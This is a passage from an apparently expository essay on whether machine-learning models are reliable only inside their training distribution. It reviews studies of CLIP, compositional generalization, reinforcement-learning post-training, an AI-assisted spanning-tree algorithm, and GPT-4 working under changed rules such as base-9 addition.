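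Interpolation also becomes rare in embedding space as the number of features grows. The researchers took a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and used its 512 internal features instead of the pixels. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90% of ImageNet's test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

Reading "close relative" as "inside the hull" would make step 2 fail for nearly every input, but that reading is too strict, because networks classify these test images well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that in high dimensions a model must extrapolate even when the training and test data follow the same distribution. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying outside the hull is little indication of how well a model will generalize.

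An input that lies outside the convex hull of the training data is not necessarily far from the data. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that CIFAR-10's test images lie outside the training hull but "not too far outside". Engineers face a related problem when they let an optimizer search over a learned model's inputs and want to keep the search where the model is valid. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) says the hull may be too conservative for this and discusses enlarging it, which leaves the engineer to decide by how much.

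A slightly different geometric rule gives the opposite answer. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) adds the affine hull, which has the same formula except that the weights α_i may be negative, and uses "hyperpolation" only for points outside this larger set. If all the training photographs are gray, for instance, the red, green and blue values of each pixel are always equal, and a color photograph lies outside the affine hull. But unless the data have a regularity like this, a few more points than dimensions are enough for the affine hull to fill the whole space. With a million training pictures in an embedding with 512 features, the affine hull would then normally contain every possible picture, even though almost none would be inside the convex hull.

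### Retraining CLIP without the close relatives

A better way to test the argument is to remove the training examples that closely resemble the test inputs, retrain the model and measure how much worse it performs. The best-known experiments of this kind, from 2023 and 2024, used CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions. It can then classify a picture by choosing the best match among captions such as "a photo of a dog", without training on that particular set of classes. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

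CLIP did surprisingly well on datasets that researchers built to be out-of-distribution for models trained on ImageNet. One of them, ImageNet-Sketch, contains sketches of the same categories as ImageNet's photographs. Either CLIP learned to recognize objects regardless of a picture's style, or its web training data included plenty of sketches.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether CLIP generalizes well because its test images resemble its training data. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and removed duplicates and near-duplicates to leave about 200 million. They measured similarity by closeness in the embedding space of an existing CLIP model. At first sight, the results favored similarity as the explanation. About 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch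 pictures had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's own training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from about 35% on sketches whose nearest training image had a similarity of only 0.38 to as much as 69% on sketches with a duplicate in the training data.

They then retrained the model on a reduced version of LAION. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one, so that LAION was no closer to the test than ImageNet is. This removed 8.3 million images, but accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14%. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the corresponding deletion lowered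 accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

So CLIP did not depend much on individual look-alikes. If it had only been matching test pictures to near-copies, its accuracy should have collapsed once those were removed. The researchers credited the scale and diversity of the data, but they also noted a limitation of the experiment. Deleting the sketches most like a test sketch of a dog leaves many sketches of cats, horses and other dogs in the training set.

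*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), the follow-up, closed that gap by removing the whole style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest. Photographs with fine texture counted as natural, and sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. They found that the most heavily pruned training set from 2023 still contained around 11 million renditions.

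They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images, and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which turned out to mix the two kinds of picture. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Training set (57 million images) | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
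| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images did not fall. The ratio was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not close the gap. The researchers call the apparent OOD generalization of web-scale models an illusion.

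"Illusion" is a little strong. A model that has seen practically no renditions still gets 17.8%, well above chance, and the study also found that models trained on more photographs need fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, so some of what they learn from photographs does transfer. But most of CLIP's advantage on sketches came from having seen sketches. The resemblance argument is therefore roughly right about the facts in this domain, since the web contains millions of similar images and training on them helps. It gives no reason to expect good performance in domains where the web has no similar images, because dataset size alone did not make up for missing renditions.

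The two studies also use different standards for what counts as OOD. Judged by the nearest single image, ImageNet-Sketch was about as far from LAION as from ImageNet after the first round of deletions, and so as OOD for CLIP as for an ImageNet model. Judged by style, it was still in-distribution for CLIP. Style predicted CLIP's performance much better, but nobody knew that before the experiment. For a request to a language model, the equivalent of style might be genre, format, topic or kind of reasoning, and it is unclear which of these would matter.

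### How many relatives an input needs

In Step 3, a relative is either present or absent. Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, examined how performance depends on how often a concept appears in the pretraining data. They studied 34 models and five pretraining datasets, and counted a concept as present when it occurred in both an image and its caption. They tested the CLIP models on 17 classification tasks, with subjects including food, pets, aircraft and satellite images, and on two tasks that required matching a text to the right image. They also studied models that generate images.

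Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

where f is the number of training examples that contain the concept, and a and b are constants. Each further gain of b points therefore takes ten times as many examples. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 raises accuracy by ten points, the next ten points take 10,000 examples and the ten after that take 100,000. The trend persisted when Udandarao and colleagues controlled for how similar individual pretraining images were to the test images, so near-copies do not explain it. They also assembled a test of rare concepts, named "Let it Wag!" after the long tail of a distribution, and the models did poorly on it across the board.

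This seriously weakens step 3. A corpus may well contain a picture of almost every bird species, but the model recognizes a species with five pictures barely better than one with none. A bigger crawl helps less than its size suggests because it mostly adds pictures of things that were already common. The training data can therefore contain something similar to nearly every input while the model still performs poorly on many of them.

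It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to current models. The CLIP models in the two retraining studies are small by 2026 standards, only match pictures with captions, and get no post-training. Synthetic training data for rare concepts may also weaken the link between a concept's frequency on the web and a model's competence with it.

### Building data that is new to a web-scale model

Researchers can rarely remove data from a large model's training, so some have tried to find test data that such models have not learned from. Lin, Bai and colleagues tried this with *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about pictures. They argue that testing on a class missing from training no longer works, because nobody can verify that a class never occurred in the web data.

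They look instead for objects that models probably learned poorly in training: things that are incidental to a picture, and familiar things in an unusual form. The photographs come from four labelled collections, two of them made for self-driving cars. CLIP and a second model, BLIP-2, score how well each photograph matches the name of an object it contains. A model flags the pair of photograph and name as OOD if it scores the pair below 0.05 or gives a higher score to the name of something else. Pairs that both models flag are "hard", and pairs that only one flags are "simple". People then check samples of the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, half of which ask whether the object is in the picture and half whether it is absent.

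GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 92% of the questions about ordinary pairs correctly, 73% of those about simple OOD pairs and 65% of those about hard ones. Guessing would give 50%. Google's Gemini scored 91%, 72% and 64%. These are large drops for questions about everyday objects, though newer models may do better.

It is less clear that the drops have anything to do with distribution. Traffic lights half hidden behind trucks are common in street photographs, so such a picture is not unusual in the sense of P(X), even though the light is hard to see. Lin and colleagues offer statistical evidence that their pairs overlap very little with the training data of open models, by their own criterion for a match. For closed models, they treat the drop in accuracy itself as a sign that the data are OOD, which is circular if we want to know whether OOD inputs cause errors. The selection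 adds to the problem. A pair enters the benchmark when CLIP matches it badly, and some of the tested models use a CLIP image encoder, so they were bound to share some of its weaknesses.

Some of the design choices also depended on accuracy. The researchers tried one, two, three and four scoring models, and most of the tested models did worst on the pairs selected by two. They took this as a sign that using two came closest to finding the models' true OOD data. A test built this way is useful for finding weaknesses, but it can't show whether unfamiliarity caused them.

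### Familiarity without a cutoff

The cutoff of 0.05 in *OODBench* is also a choice. On one of the street-scene collections, lowering it to 0.005 reduced the number of hard pairs from 9,882 to 4,274. Llama-3.2-Vision, an open model from Meta, scored about 59% on the hard pairs with either cutoff, but its accuracy on the simple pairs fell from 66% to 61% with the lower one, so the difference between simple and hard nearly disappeared. As with the brightened images that Guérin and colleagues tested, the data had no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images.

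In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Long, Zhang and colleagues think that there is no point at which an input becomes out-of-distribution (OOD). They compare the question to the sorites paradox, the ancient puzzle about how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Older benchmarks hide this difficulty by using class labels to decide what counts as OOD. If "African elephant" is a training class and "African bush elephant" is not, a picture labeled "African bush elephant" counts as OOD, although it may show the same kind of animal.

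Their alternative is to measure how far each picture has shifted. They split CLIP's features into a part for content and a part for style, and take the distance from a test picture x to the nearest training picture in each part. For content this is

$$D_{sem}(x) = \min_i \; \text{dist}\big(x_{sem},\, x_{i,sem}\big)$$

One study divided ImageNet-21K, a very large set of labelled pictures, into 64 groups, using eight levels of content shift and eight of style shift from the usual ImageNet training set. It then tested eight standard detectors on the groups. For most of them, the AUROC was nearly 40 points higher at the largest content shift than at the smallest, though content shift hardly affected two of the detectors. This helps explain why AUROCs vary so much with the choice of OOD data.

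Degrees of shift are an improvement on a yes-or-no label, but they still depend on the measure, which here comes from CLIP, a model that was itself trained on web data. To decide where a system should start to defer, an engineer also needs to know how accuracy changes with distance. The sketch experiment of 2023 gives one such curve, from 35% accuracy at a similarity of 0.38 to 69% for duplicates. An engineer who accepts 60% accuracy could set a cutoff on this curve, but no cutoff would achieve 95%, because CLIP misclassified almost a third of the sketches even when its training data contained a copy.

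## New combinations of familiar parts

The question about the fnurzle combined glass, noise, living rooms and falling objects in a way that probably nobody had before, though each is common on the web. Much of what people ask of language models is new only in this sense. For example, someone might ask for a wedding speech in the style of a tax form, or a program that converts one obscure file format to another. Such requests have compositional novelty, which means that their parts occurred in training but not in that combination.

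### Telling a new combination from a new part

We can make the definition exact if we can list the parts. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) does this for models that generate pictures from captions. Each training picture shows one colored shape partly hidden behind another, and four factors describe it, the color and shape of each. There are three colors and three shapes, and the two shapes in a picture never share a color, so there are 54 possible combinations.

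Let S be the set of combinations that occur in training. A combination f = (f₁, …, f_m) is out-of-distribution if it is not in S. It is *compositionally* out-of-distribution if, in addition, each of its values occurs in the same position in some training combination:

$$f \notin S \quad \text{and} \quad \text{for every } j \text{ there is an } s \in S \text{ with } s_j = f_j$$

Suppose we delete every picture of a blue circle behind a red triangle and keep the rest. The training data still contain blue shapes at the back, circles at the back, red shapes in front and triangles in front, so the deleted combination is compositionally novel. A yellow circle is a different case, because the model has never seen yellow. In an intermediate case, green shapes appear in front but never at the back, so a green circle behind a red triangle puts a familiar color in an unfamiliar place. Aparicio Rodriguez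 and colleagues call such a combination positionally out-of-distribution if training included the same values in another order.

All of this depends on the list of factors, and ordinary text has no predefined list. "Fnurzle" is a new part if the parts are words, but a new combination of old parts if they are tokens. If the parts are letters, every English sentence that nobody has written yet is also a new combination of old parts. Anyone claiming compositional novelty therefore has to specify the parts as well as the reference distribution.

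### More combinations than any corpus can hold

In 2023, people disputed whether language models were "stochastic parrots" that could only repeat patterns from their training text. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tried to settle part of this dispute by counting, in *Skill-Mix*. They listed language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"). Their test picks k skills and a topic at random, and the model must write a few sentences on the topic that illustrate all k skills. In one trial, the topic was dueling and the skills were self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and common-knowledge physics. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote about a duelist who boasts that victory is as certain as an object's fall and that only uneven ground could cause a loss.

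With 1,000 skills taken five at a time, the number of possible sets is

$$\binom{1000}{5} \approx 8.25 \times 10^{12}$$

and 1,000 topics bring the number of combinations to about 8 × 10^15. That is more than 80 combinations for every token in a corpus of 10^14 tokens. One could object that a passage may show more than five skills and so cover many sets at once. But if we cut that corpus into passages of 60 tokens and generously suppose that each shows eight skills, each passage covers 56 sets of five, and the whole corpus still covers only about 1% of the combinations.

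Yu and colleagues ran a smaller test, with 101 skills and 100 topics, which allow about 8 billion combinations of five skills and one topic. A large corpus has more short passages than that, so they also relied on rarity, choosing topics whose names make up about one word in a million. They estimated that when GPT-4 succeeded with five skills, at least a third of its texts combined skills and a topic that had never occurred together in its training data. With six skills, the estimated share was above half. They found no similar evidence for any other model at the time, and most of those models could not handle even three skills.

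These are estimates about a corpus that nobody outside OpenAI has seen, and language models did the grading, with spot checks by people. The count also treats all sets of skills as equally new, though *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) notes that two rhetorical skills or two logical ones may be easier to combine than one of each. Familiarity with the individual skills still mattered, since the test became much harder for most models when Yu and colleagues dropped 17 skills that turned out to be frequent on the web.

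### Whether recombination counts as leaving the distribution

Language models can combine things that never occurred together in their training data. This makes it hard to say what the common skeptical claim that they are reliable only inside their training distribution means.

The skeptic's claim is nearly empty if recombinations count as inside the training distribution, and false if they count as outside. If they count as inside, the distribution includes everything anyone has written and everything that could be assembled from it, at any level of abstraction, so it is difficult to name a request that falls outside. A new theorem uses old definitions and old rules of inference, and even the fnurzle is inside if we allow "unknown noun" as a familiar part. If recombinations count as outside, GPT-4 was already working outside its training distribution when it wrote the duelist's boast, and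 today's models do so in almost every long conversation, mostly without trouble.

Either convention would be harmless if people applied it consistently. The usual mistake is to switch between them, dismissing a success as "only recombination" but treating a failure as proof that the request was outside the training distribution. Explained this way, any result fits. The claim is useful only if people can use it to predict which new combinations a model will get wrong. To test such predictions, researchers need to know which combinations the model has already seen, so in practice they have to train one from scratch on data they made themselves.

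### Two operations, with one sequence missing

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on strings of letters, using two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string and then the final one. Writing out intermediate steps before the answer is called chain-of-thought reasoning.

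The models gave a fully correct solution 100% of the time on sequences of operations that had occurred in training, but 0.01% of the time when they were trained on three of the four possible sequences and tested on the fourth.

When asked to move the first letter twice, the models always wrote the correct intermediate string but almost never the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models used the most similar sequence from their training, which starts with the same operation and ends with the other one. A second experiment trained models only on "replace, then move" and tested them on "move, then replace". They got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order (APPLE becomes CCYRN), so a model could apply them in the trained order instead of the requested one and still produce the right string.

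The models generally learned the missing sequence quickly when examples of it made up about 0.015% of a further round of training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

They also offer a theorem, which does less than it seems to. It bounds the average loss on test data by the loss on training data plus a small sampling term and

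$$2B\,\Delta(D_{train}, D_{test})$$

where B is the largest possible loss and Δ is the total variation distance, a measure of how little two distributions overlap that runs from 0 to 1. If the test consists only of a sequence that never occurred in training, the two distributions don't overlap at all and Δ is 1. The bound is then at least 2B, twice the worst loss possible. A model that composes perfectly satisfies it, and so does one that always fails. Any case for the mirage has to come from the experiments.

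These models may also have failed because, with two operations and at most four sequences, a model can do perfectly in training by memorizing each sequence as a unit, without having to learn that the instruction has two separate slots. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues varied single concepts instead of combinations and found a similar threshold effect. Their models' ability to produce a concept rose sharply once a small number of pictures contained it.

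### What reinforcement learning adds

The models in the string experiment learned from worked examples. Frontier models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they try out their own answers, and this might let them discover combinations they were never shown. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, using models of about 45 million parameters. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

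The tasks were again operations on short strings. A "traversal" replaces each character according to a fixed table, so that TSKE3 becomes 4EUOT, and a "shift" moves the first character to the end. Pretraining used 67 million samples in which the model did two traversals or two shifts. The test combined one traversal with one shift. After pretraining, the model was fine-tuned on 2,000 examples of the familiar tasks and trained with GRPO on 1,000 problems.

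Without mixed examples in pretraining, the models got 0% of the mixed tasks right, and GRPO didn't help, even when run on the mixed tasks themselves. When 2.5% of the pretraining data were mixed examples, exact matches rose to 75%. GRPO could then add up to 6 percentage points for a shift followed by a traversal and up to 10 for the opposite order.

Ni and colleagues explain this with the formula for ideal post-training that came up earlier, where a reward r multiplies an answer's odds by e^(r/β). Let Q be the total probability that the model gives to correct answers before reinforcement learning, and let a correct answer earn a reward of 1. Afterwards the probability is

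$$\frac{Qa}{(1-Q) + Qa}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}$$

If Q is 0, it stays 0. With β = 0.1, a is about 22,000, so a model that was right once in 10,000 attempts ends up right 69% of the time, while one that was right once in ten billion ends up right about twice in a million. In practice, the second model would never produce a correct answer for training to reinforce.

The mathematics is sound, but it treats each prompt separately. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so practice on easy problems can raise Q on harder ones before the model ever attempts them. Ni and colleagues' own data include an example. Models pretrained only on two-step and three-step traversals scored 0% on single steps, apparently because they had never had to stop after one. GRPO on single steps then raised exact matches by 6 percentage points. The longer tasks already contained the single step, and extracting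 a part seems to be easier than combining several.

### Skills learned separately

A larger pretrained model starts with far more varied experience, so it might do better. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model of 7 billion parameters, and generated mathematics problems from templates so that they could control what the model practiced. They distinguish three kinds of generalization:

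- *Exploratory*: the same method on a harder instance, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practice on an eight-sided one.
- *Compositional*: a problem that needs two skills practiced separately. After practice in finding common divisors of whole numbers and in factoring polynomials, the model has to find a common divisor of two polynomials.
- *Transformative*: a problem that looks like the practice problems but where the practiced method fails or becomes hopelessly long, and a different idea is needed.

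They gave the model reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems in each setting. In some subjects, the training carried over well to harder problems. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house from a list of clues, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the practiced difficulty and by 53 above it. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points. Accuracy on compositional problems mostly rose by 6 points or less, and it did not improve on the polynomial example. On transformative problems, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. In one setting, about the rank of a matrix, training strengthened an approach that was wrong for the transformative problems, and accuracy on them fell from 70% to 40% while accuracy on the practiced problems rose by 56 points.

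Some of the compositional failures may come from weak component skills. Accuracy on one such skill, pattern matching, rose from 6% to only 22%, and a model that weak at a skill can't be expected to do well on problems that need it. But Sun and colleagues report that in almost all their settings, the model failed to combine even skills it had mastered separately.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on operations that programs perform on stored data. An atomic task is one operation, such as inserting a 4 at position 2 (counting from 0) of the list [1, 2, 3]. A compound task chains several operations, such as inserting that 4, deleting the first item, inserting a 5 at position 1, and reporting the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3].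 They trained one copy of each model only on atomic tasks and another only on compound tasks, for the same number of steps.

Training on atomic tasks improved performance on those tasks but did little for compound ones, while training on compound tasks greatly improved compound performance and left models about as good at atomic tasks as models trained only on those. The gap was widest for tasks that split into branches and later merge the results. On these, models trained on single operations performed those operations nearly perfectly, but their performance dropped quickly to almost zero on the whole task. A small trial with requests that need several calls to outside software tools showed the same pattern.

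Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of single operations will fail about 26% of chains of thirty, if its mistakes are independent and it never corrects one. Nobody needs the idea of distribution shift to account for that. He and colleagues separate this from a second cause in a bound on the failure rate of a chain of T steps:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T \,\varepsilon$$

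Here ε is the error rate on the atomic tasks used in training, and C_T measures how well those tasks cover the situations that arise in the middle of a chain. At best C_T equals T, which reflects only the accumulation of errors. It is larger when correct work on a chain leads to intermediate states that were rare in atomic practice, for instance right after a switch from inserting to deleting. Each operation is then familiar, but the model lacks practice with the state that one operation leaves for the next. An engineer could look for such gaps only by working through the task, because they aren't visible in the wording of the request.

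*When Skills Fail to Compose*, a paper from November 2026, finds that models combine two newly taught skills far more accurately when they write down the intermediate result. The experiments taught each skill to several open models of up to 7 billion parameters as a "soft prompt", a block of 20 learned vectors placed in front of the input, without changing the models' weights. With both skills in a single call, the average accuracy of the combination was at most 7.6%. With two calls, the second taking the first's output as its input, it was between 88.2% and 100%.

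The same paper gives evidence that what a person counts as one part, such as "swap neighboring digits", need not be one interchangeable part for a model. On two models, the researchers trained skills alongside particular partner skills until the pairs worked, with median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3%. They then swapped each partner for another block that had learned the same operation independently and scored at least 90% on its own. The medians fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, although a researcher would have described the combination the same way before and after the swap. Soft prompts are an unusual way to teach a model a skill, though, and skills acquired together in pretraining may combine better.

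### How far small models can speak for large ones

One objection is that these models are small and most were trained on toy data. Zhao and colleagues found that their results hardly changed between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and that two pretrained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters showed similar trends when fine-tuned on the same artificial tasks. But fine-tuning on one narrow task doesn't closely resemble how a frontier model learns. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may not capture the variety of natural language and that nobody can measure how much a test differs from a commercial model's training data.

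A current frontier model can presumably move and replace the letters of APPLE in any order, or write a two-line program that does it. Pretraining on the web probably makes this possible, because it shows a model countless combinations of many skills, so combining skills is itself familiar. The string experiments leave out this pretraining, and a model that has seen only two operations has had almost no chance to learn to combine skills. Some results that He and colleagues cite support this explanation. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger models and more data can produce generalization to unseen combinations if the training tasks cover enough of them. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach models to nest string operations. Other work that He and colleagues cite found that coverage alone isn't always enough.

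The small experiments still show that a model can master every part and fail completely on a combination, and that a very small share of combined examples can be enough to fix this. No study of a closed model could establish that. If a share of 0.015% or 2.5% is enough, the web probably has enough examples of common pairs of skills, but not of rare pairs or long chains. Frontier models would have to be tested directly to find out how they do on those.

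### An algorithm for a problem from 1926

By 2026 the strongest evidence came from open problems. In August, computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* listed ten more significant problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal OpenAI model had solved. Open problems are a cleaner test than Skill-Mix in one respect, because no one had found the answers, so nobody has to estimate whether they were in the training data.

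The minimum spanning tree problem is a good example because it is easy to state and the researchers described what the AI did. Given a network of n points and m possible links, each with a weight, the task is to find the set of links that connects all the points with the lowest total weight. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) cites work on the problem from as early as Otakar Borůvka's in 1926. Any method has to look at every link, so no method can do better than linear time, a number of steps proportional to m.

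*Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* described it as an open question whether a method could find the cheapest tree in linear time without random choices and using the costs only by comparing them. Karger, Klein and Tarjan had a linear-time method, but it uses random choices. Fredman and Willard had a linear-time method without randomness, but it does more with the costs than compare them. Chazelle's method uses only comparisons and no random choices, but it takes a number of steps proportional to m times α(m, n), where α grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network anyone could store. Linear-time methods also existed for checking whether a proposed tree is the cheapest.

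On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave such a method in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. According to their account, which Aaronson quoted that month in a blog post, "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on a related problem about networks, describes a smaller role for AI, crediting GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra with help on some of the proofs and on the writing.

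The algorithm was new, but its parts may not have been. The earlier methods are in papers and textbooks that a web-scale corpus almost certainly includes. Any valid proof can be called a recombination if it is divided finely enough, because every valid proof consists of familiar kinds of inference. If this proof is divided into whole techniques instead, one of them might be new, but only specialists could tell, and they would need to understand the proof first. In *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, Brumfiel (2026) reports on another AI proof, this one of a century-old hypothesis, and raises the question of whether anyone will ever understand it.

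Recombining known parts can produce good work. Dixon, Rauch and Tarjan built their linear-time method for checking a spanning tree from an algorithm of Tarjan's, a bound of Komlós's and a technique of Gabow and Tarjan's for dividing up trees, and computer scientists count that as a discovery. If the same standard applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, we can infer little about what the model can't do from the claim that it only recombines.

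The spanning tree result rules out the strong reading of the small experiments, that a language model can't solve a problem unless it has practiced that combination of parts. Decades of failure suggest that standard methods weren't enough for the spanning tree problem, so the result also makes the near-zero scores on transformative problems in *OMEGA* look like a limit of the 7-billion-parameter model in that study. It doesn't contradict Ni and colleagues' formula, because a large model that reasons at length can write down intermediate results, check them and drop an approach that fails, so its chance of reaching a correct answer may be small but not negligible. The experiment comparing one call with two suggests how much writing down intermediate results can help on its own.

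A single proof is weak evidence that a model is reliable. Researchers publish the attempts that worked, and a model that solves a famous problem may still fail on many others of the same kind. An unreliable solver is also more useful in fields where people can check its answers. Khanna, Putterman and Song could check the proof, so a wrong attempt would only have taken some of their time. A user who asks for a new combination of legal clauses may have no way to check the result.

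The case also shows that an answer can be new even when the input is familiar. A request for a deterministic linear-time spanning tree algorithm is very familiar, because textbooks have stated the problem for decades. Older models would have failed on the same request. Nobody could have distinguished it by wording alone from a homework exercise on the same topic, though a much weaker model would get the exercise right.

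## Familiar inputs with an unfamiliar task or situation

A familiar-looking request can be hard because nobody has found the answer, as with the spanning tree problem. An input can also look familiar when its usual answer is wrong. In task novelty, this happens because the rule that maps inputs to correct outputs is unfamiliar. In situational novelty, unfamiliar circumstances change which action is right, and the input may contain no evidence of them.

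### A sum in base 9

Most people would answer "27 + 62" with 89, which is right in base 10, but in base 9 the answer is 100. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so 89 isn't a base-9 number. Each place is worth nine times the place to its right, so 27 stands for twenty-five (2 × 9 + 7) and 62 stands for fifty-six. Their total is eighty-one, or 9 × 9, which is written as 100. The school method also works if we carry at nine instead of ten. 7 and 2 make nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again.

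In the notation used for the pet classifier, P(Y | X) has changed and P(X) has not, so the model can't detect the change from the sum alone. Usually the prompt does mention the base, but this adds only two or three words, which are also familiar because textbooks on number systems are full of them. We could call the prompt a new combination of familiar parts, like the wedding speech in the style of a tax form, except that the sum already has a well-practiced answer, which the model has to avoid giving.

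Some answers also stay the same when the rule changes. The sum 23 + 41 is 64 in both base 9 and base 10, because neither column adds up to nine or more. This holds for about 24% of all sums of two two-digit base-9 numbers, so a model that ignored the instruction to use base 9 and added in base 10 would still get those right.

### GPT-4 under changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built eleven tests on this principle. They treat a task as a function

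$$f_w : X \to Y$$

where w is a "world", meaning the set of conditions under which the task takes place, such as the number base. The default world is the one behind most examples of the task in text corpora. A "counterfactual" world changes a condition but keeps the general procedure, so a model that has learned addition as such should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10. Wu and colleagues don't claim that their counterfactual worlds are missing from the training data, only that they are less common there.

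A model might fail such a test only because it misread the instruction. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question that depends on the same change. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, which shows whether the model knows when to carry. The table gives some of their results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four models they tested, when they asked it to reason step by step.

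| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Easier question under the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers, in base 10 or base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting what a program prints, counting list items from 0 or from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Drawing conclusions from premises that fit common sense or violate it | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Placing objects in a room, with the usual compass axes or with axes turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100.0% |

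GPT-4 mostly interpreted the changed rule correctly but failed to apply it. The other three models usually did worse. GPT-3.5 scored 9.8% on base-9 addition with step-by-step reasoning, while an early Claude and Google's PaLM-2 both scored below 1%.

The programming test used an invented language, "ThonPy", which is identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Nobody had published programs in ThonPy, although other languages such as MATLAB and R also count from 1. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 164 standard programming problems, and it solved 87.4% at the first attempt in Python but 68.2% in ThonPy. This drop understates the effect of the change, because an ordinary Python solution still passes many of the problems under the new rule. On the 53 problems where the ordinary solution would fail, GPT-4's score fell from 82.5% to 40.5%.

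Differences in difficulty don't explain GPT-4's scores across bases well. It scored 74.0% in base 16, which needs six extra digits written as letters, and 60.2% in base 8. Programmers use both. In bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rare, it scored 38.6% and 56.5%. Wu and colleagues admit that they can't fully exclude difficulty as an explanation, since sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average and there may be no objective measure of difficulty. On the room test, GPT-4 scored much higher when only north and south changed places (71%) than when the axes turned by 180 degrees. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first change is familiar from graphics software in which the vertical axis points down.

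Familiarity with the rule therefore predicted accuracy. To anticipate GPT-4's errors, a measure of novelty would have needed a reference distribution over rules and a way to identify the rule from a few words in the prompt.

GPT-4 also had more of the ability than its first score suggests. Its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 48.1% with one worked example in the prompt, to 79.7% with four, and to 88.4% with sixteen. The examples didn't change the model's weights, but they made it more likely to use a procedure it could already carry out, at least roughly. Much of the original failure therefore looks like a habit rather than a missing skill, which makes it easier for an engineer to reduce by adding examples to the prompt.

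### Changed rules in 2025 and 2026

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current frontier model can presumably add in base 9 easily or write a short program to do it. Newer tests introduce a change and require the model to trace its consequences through several steps.

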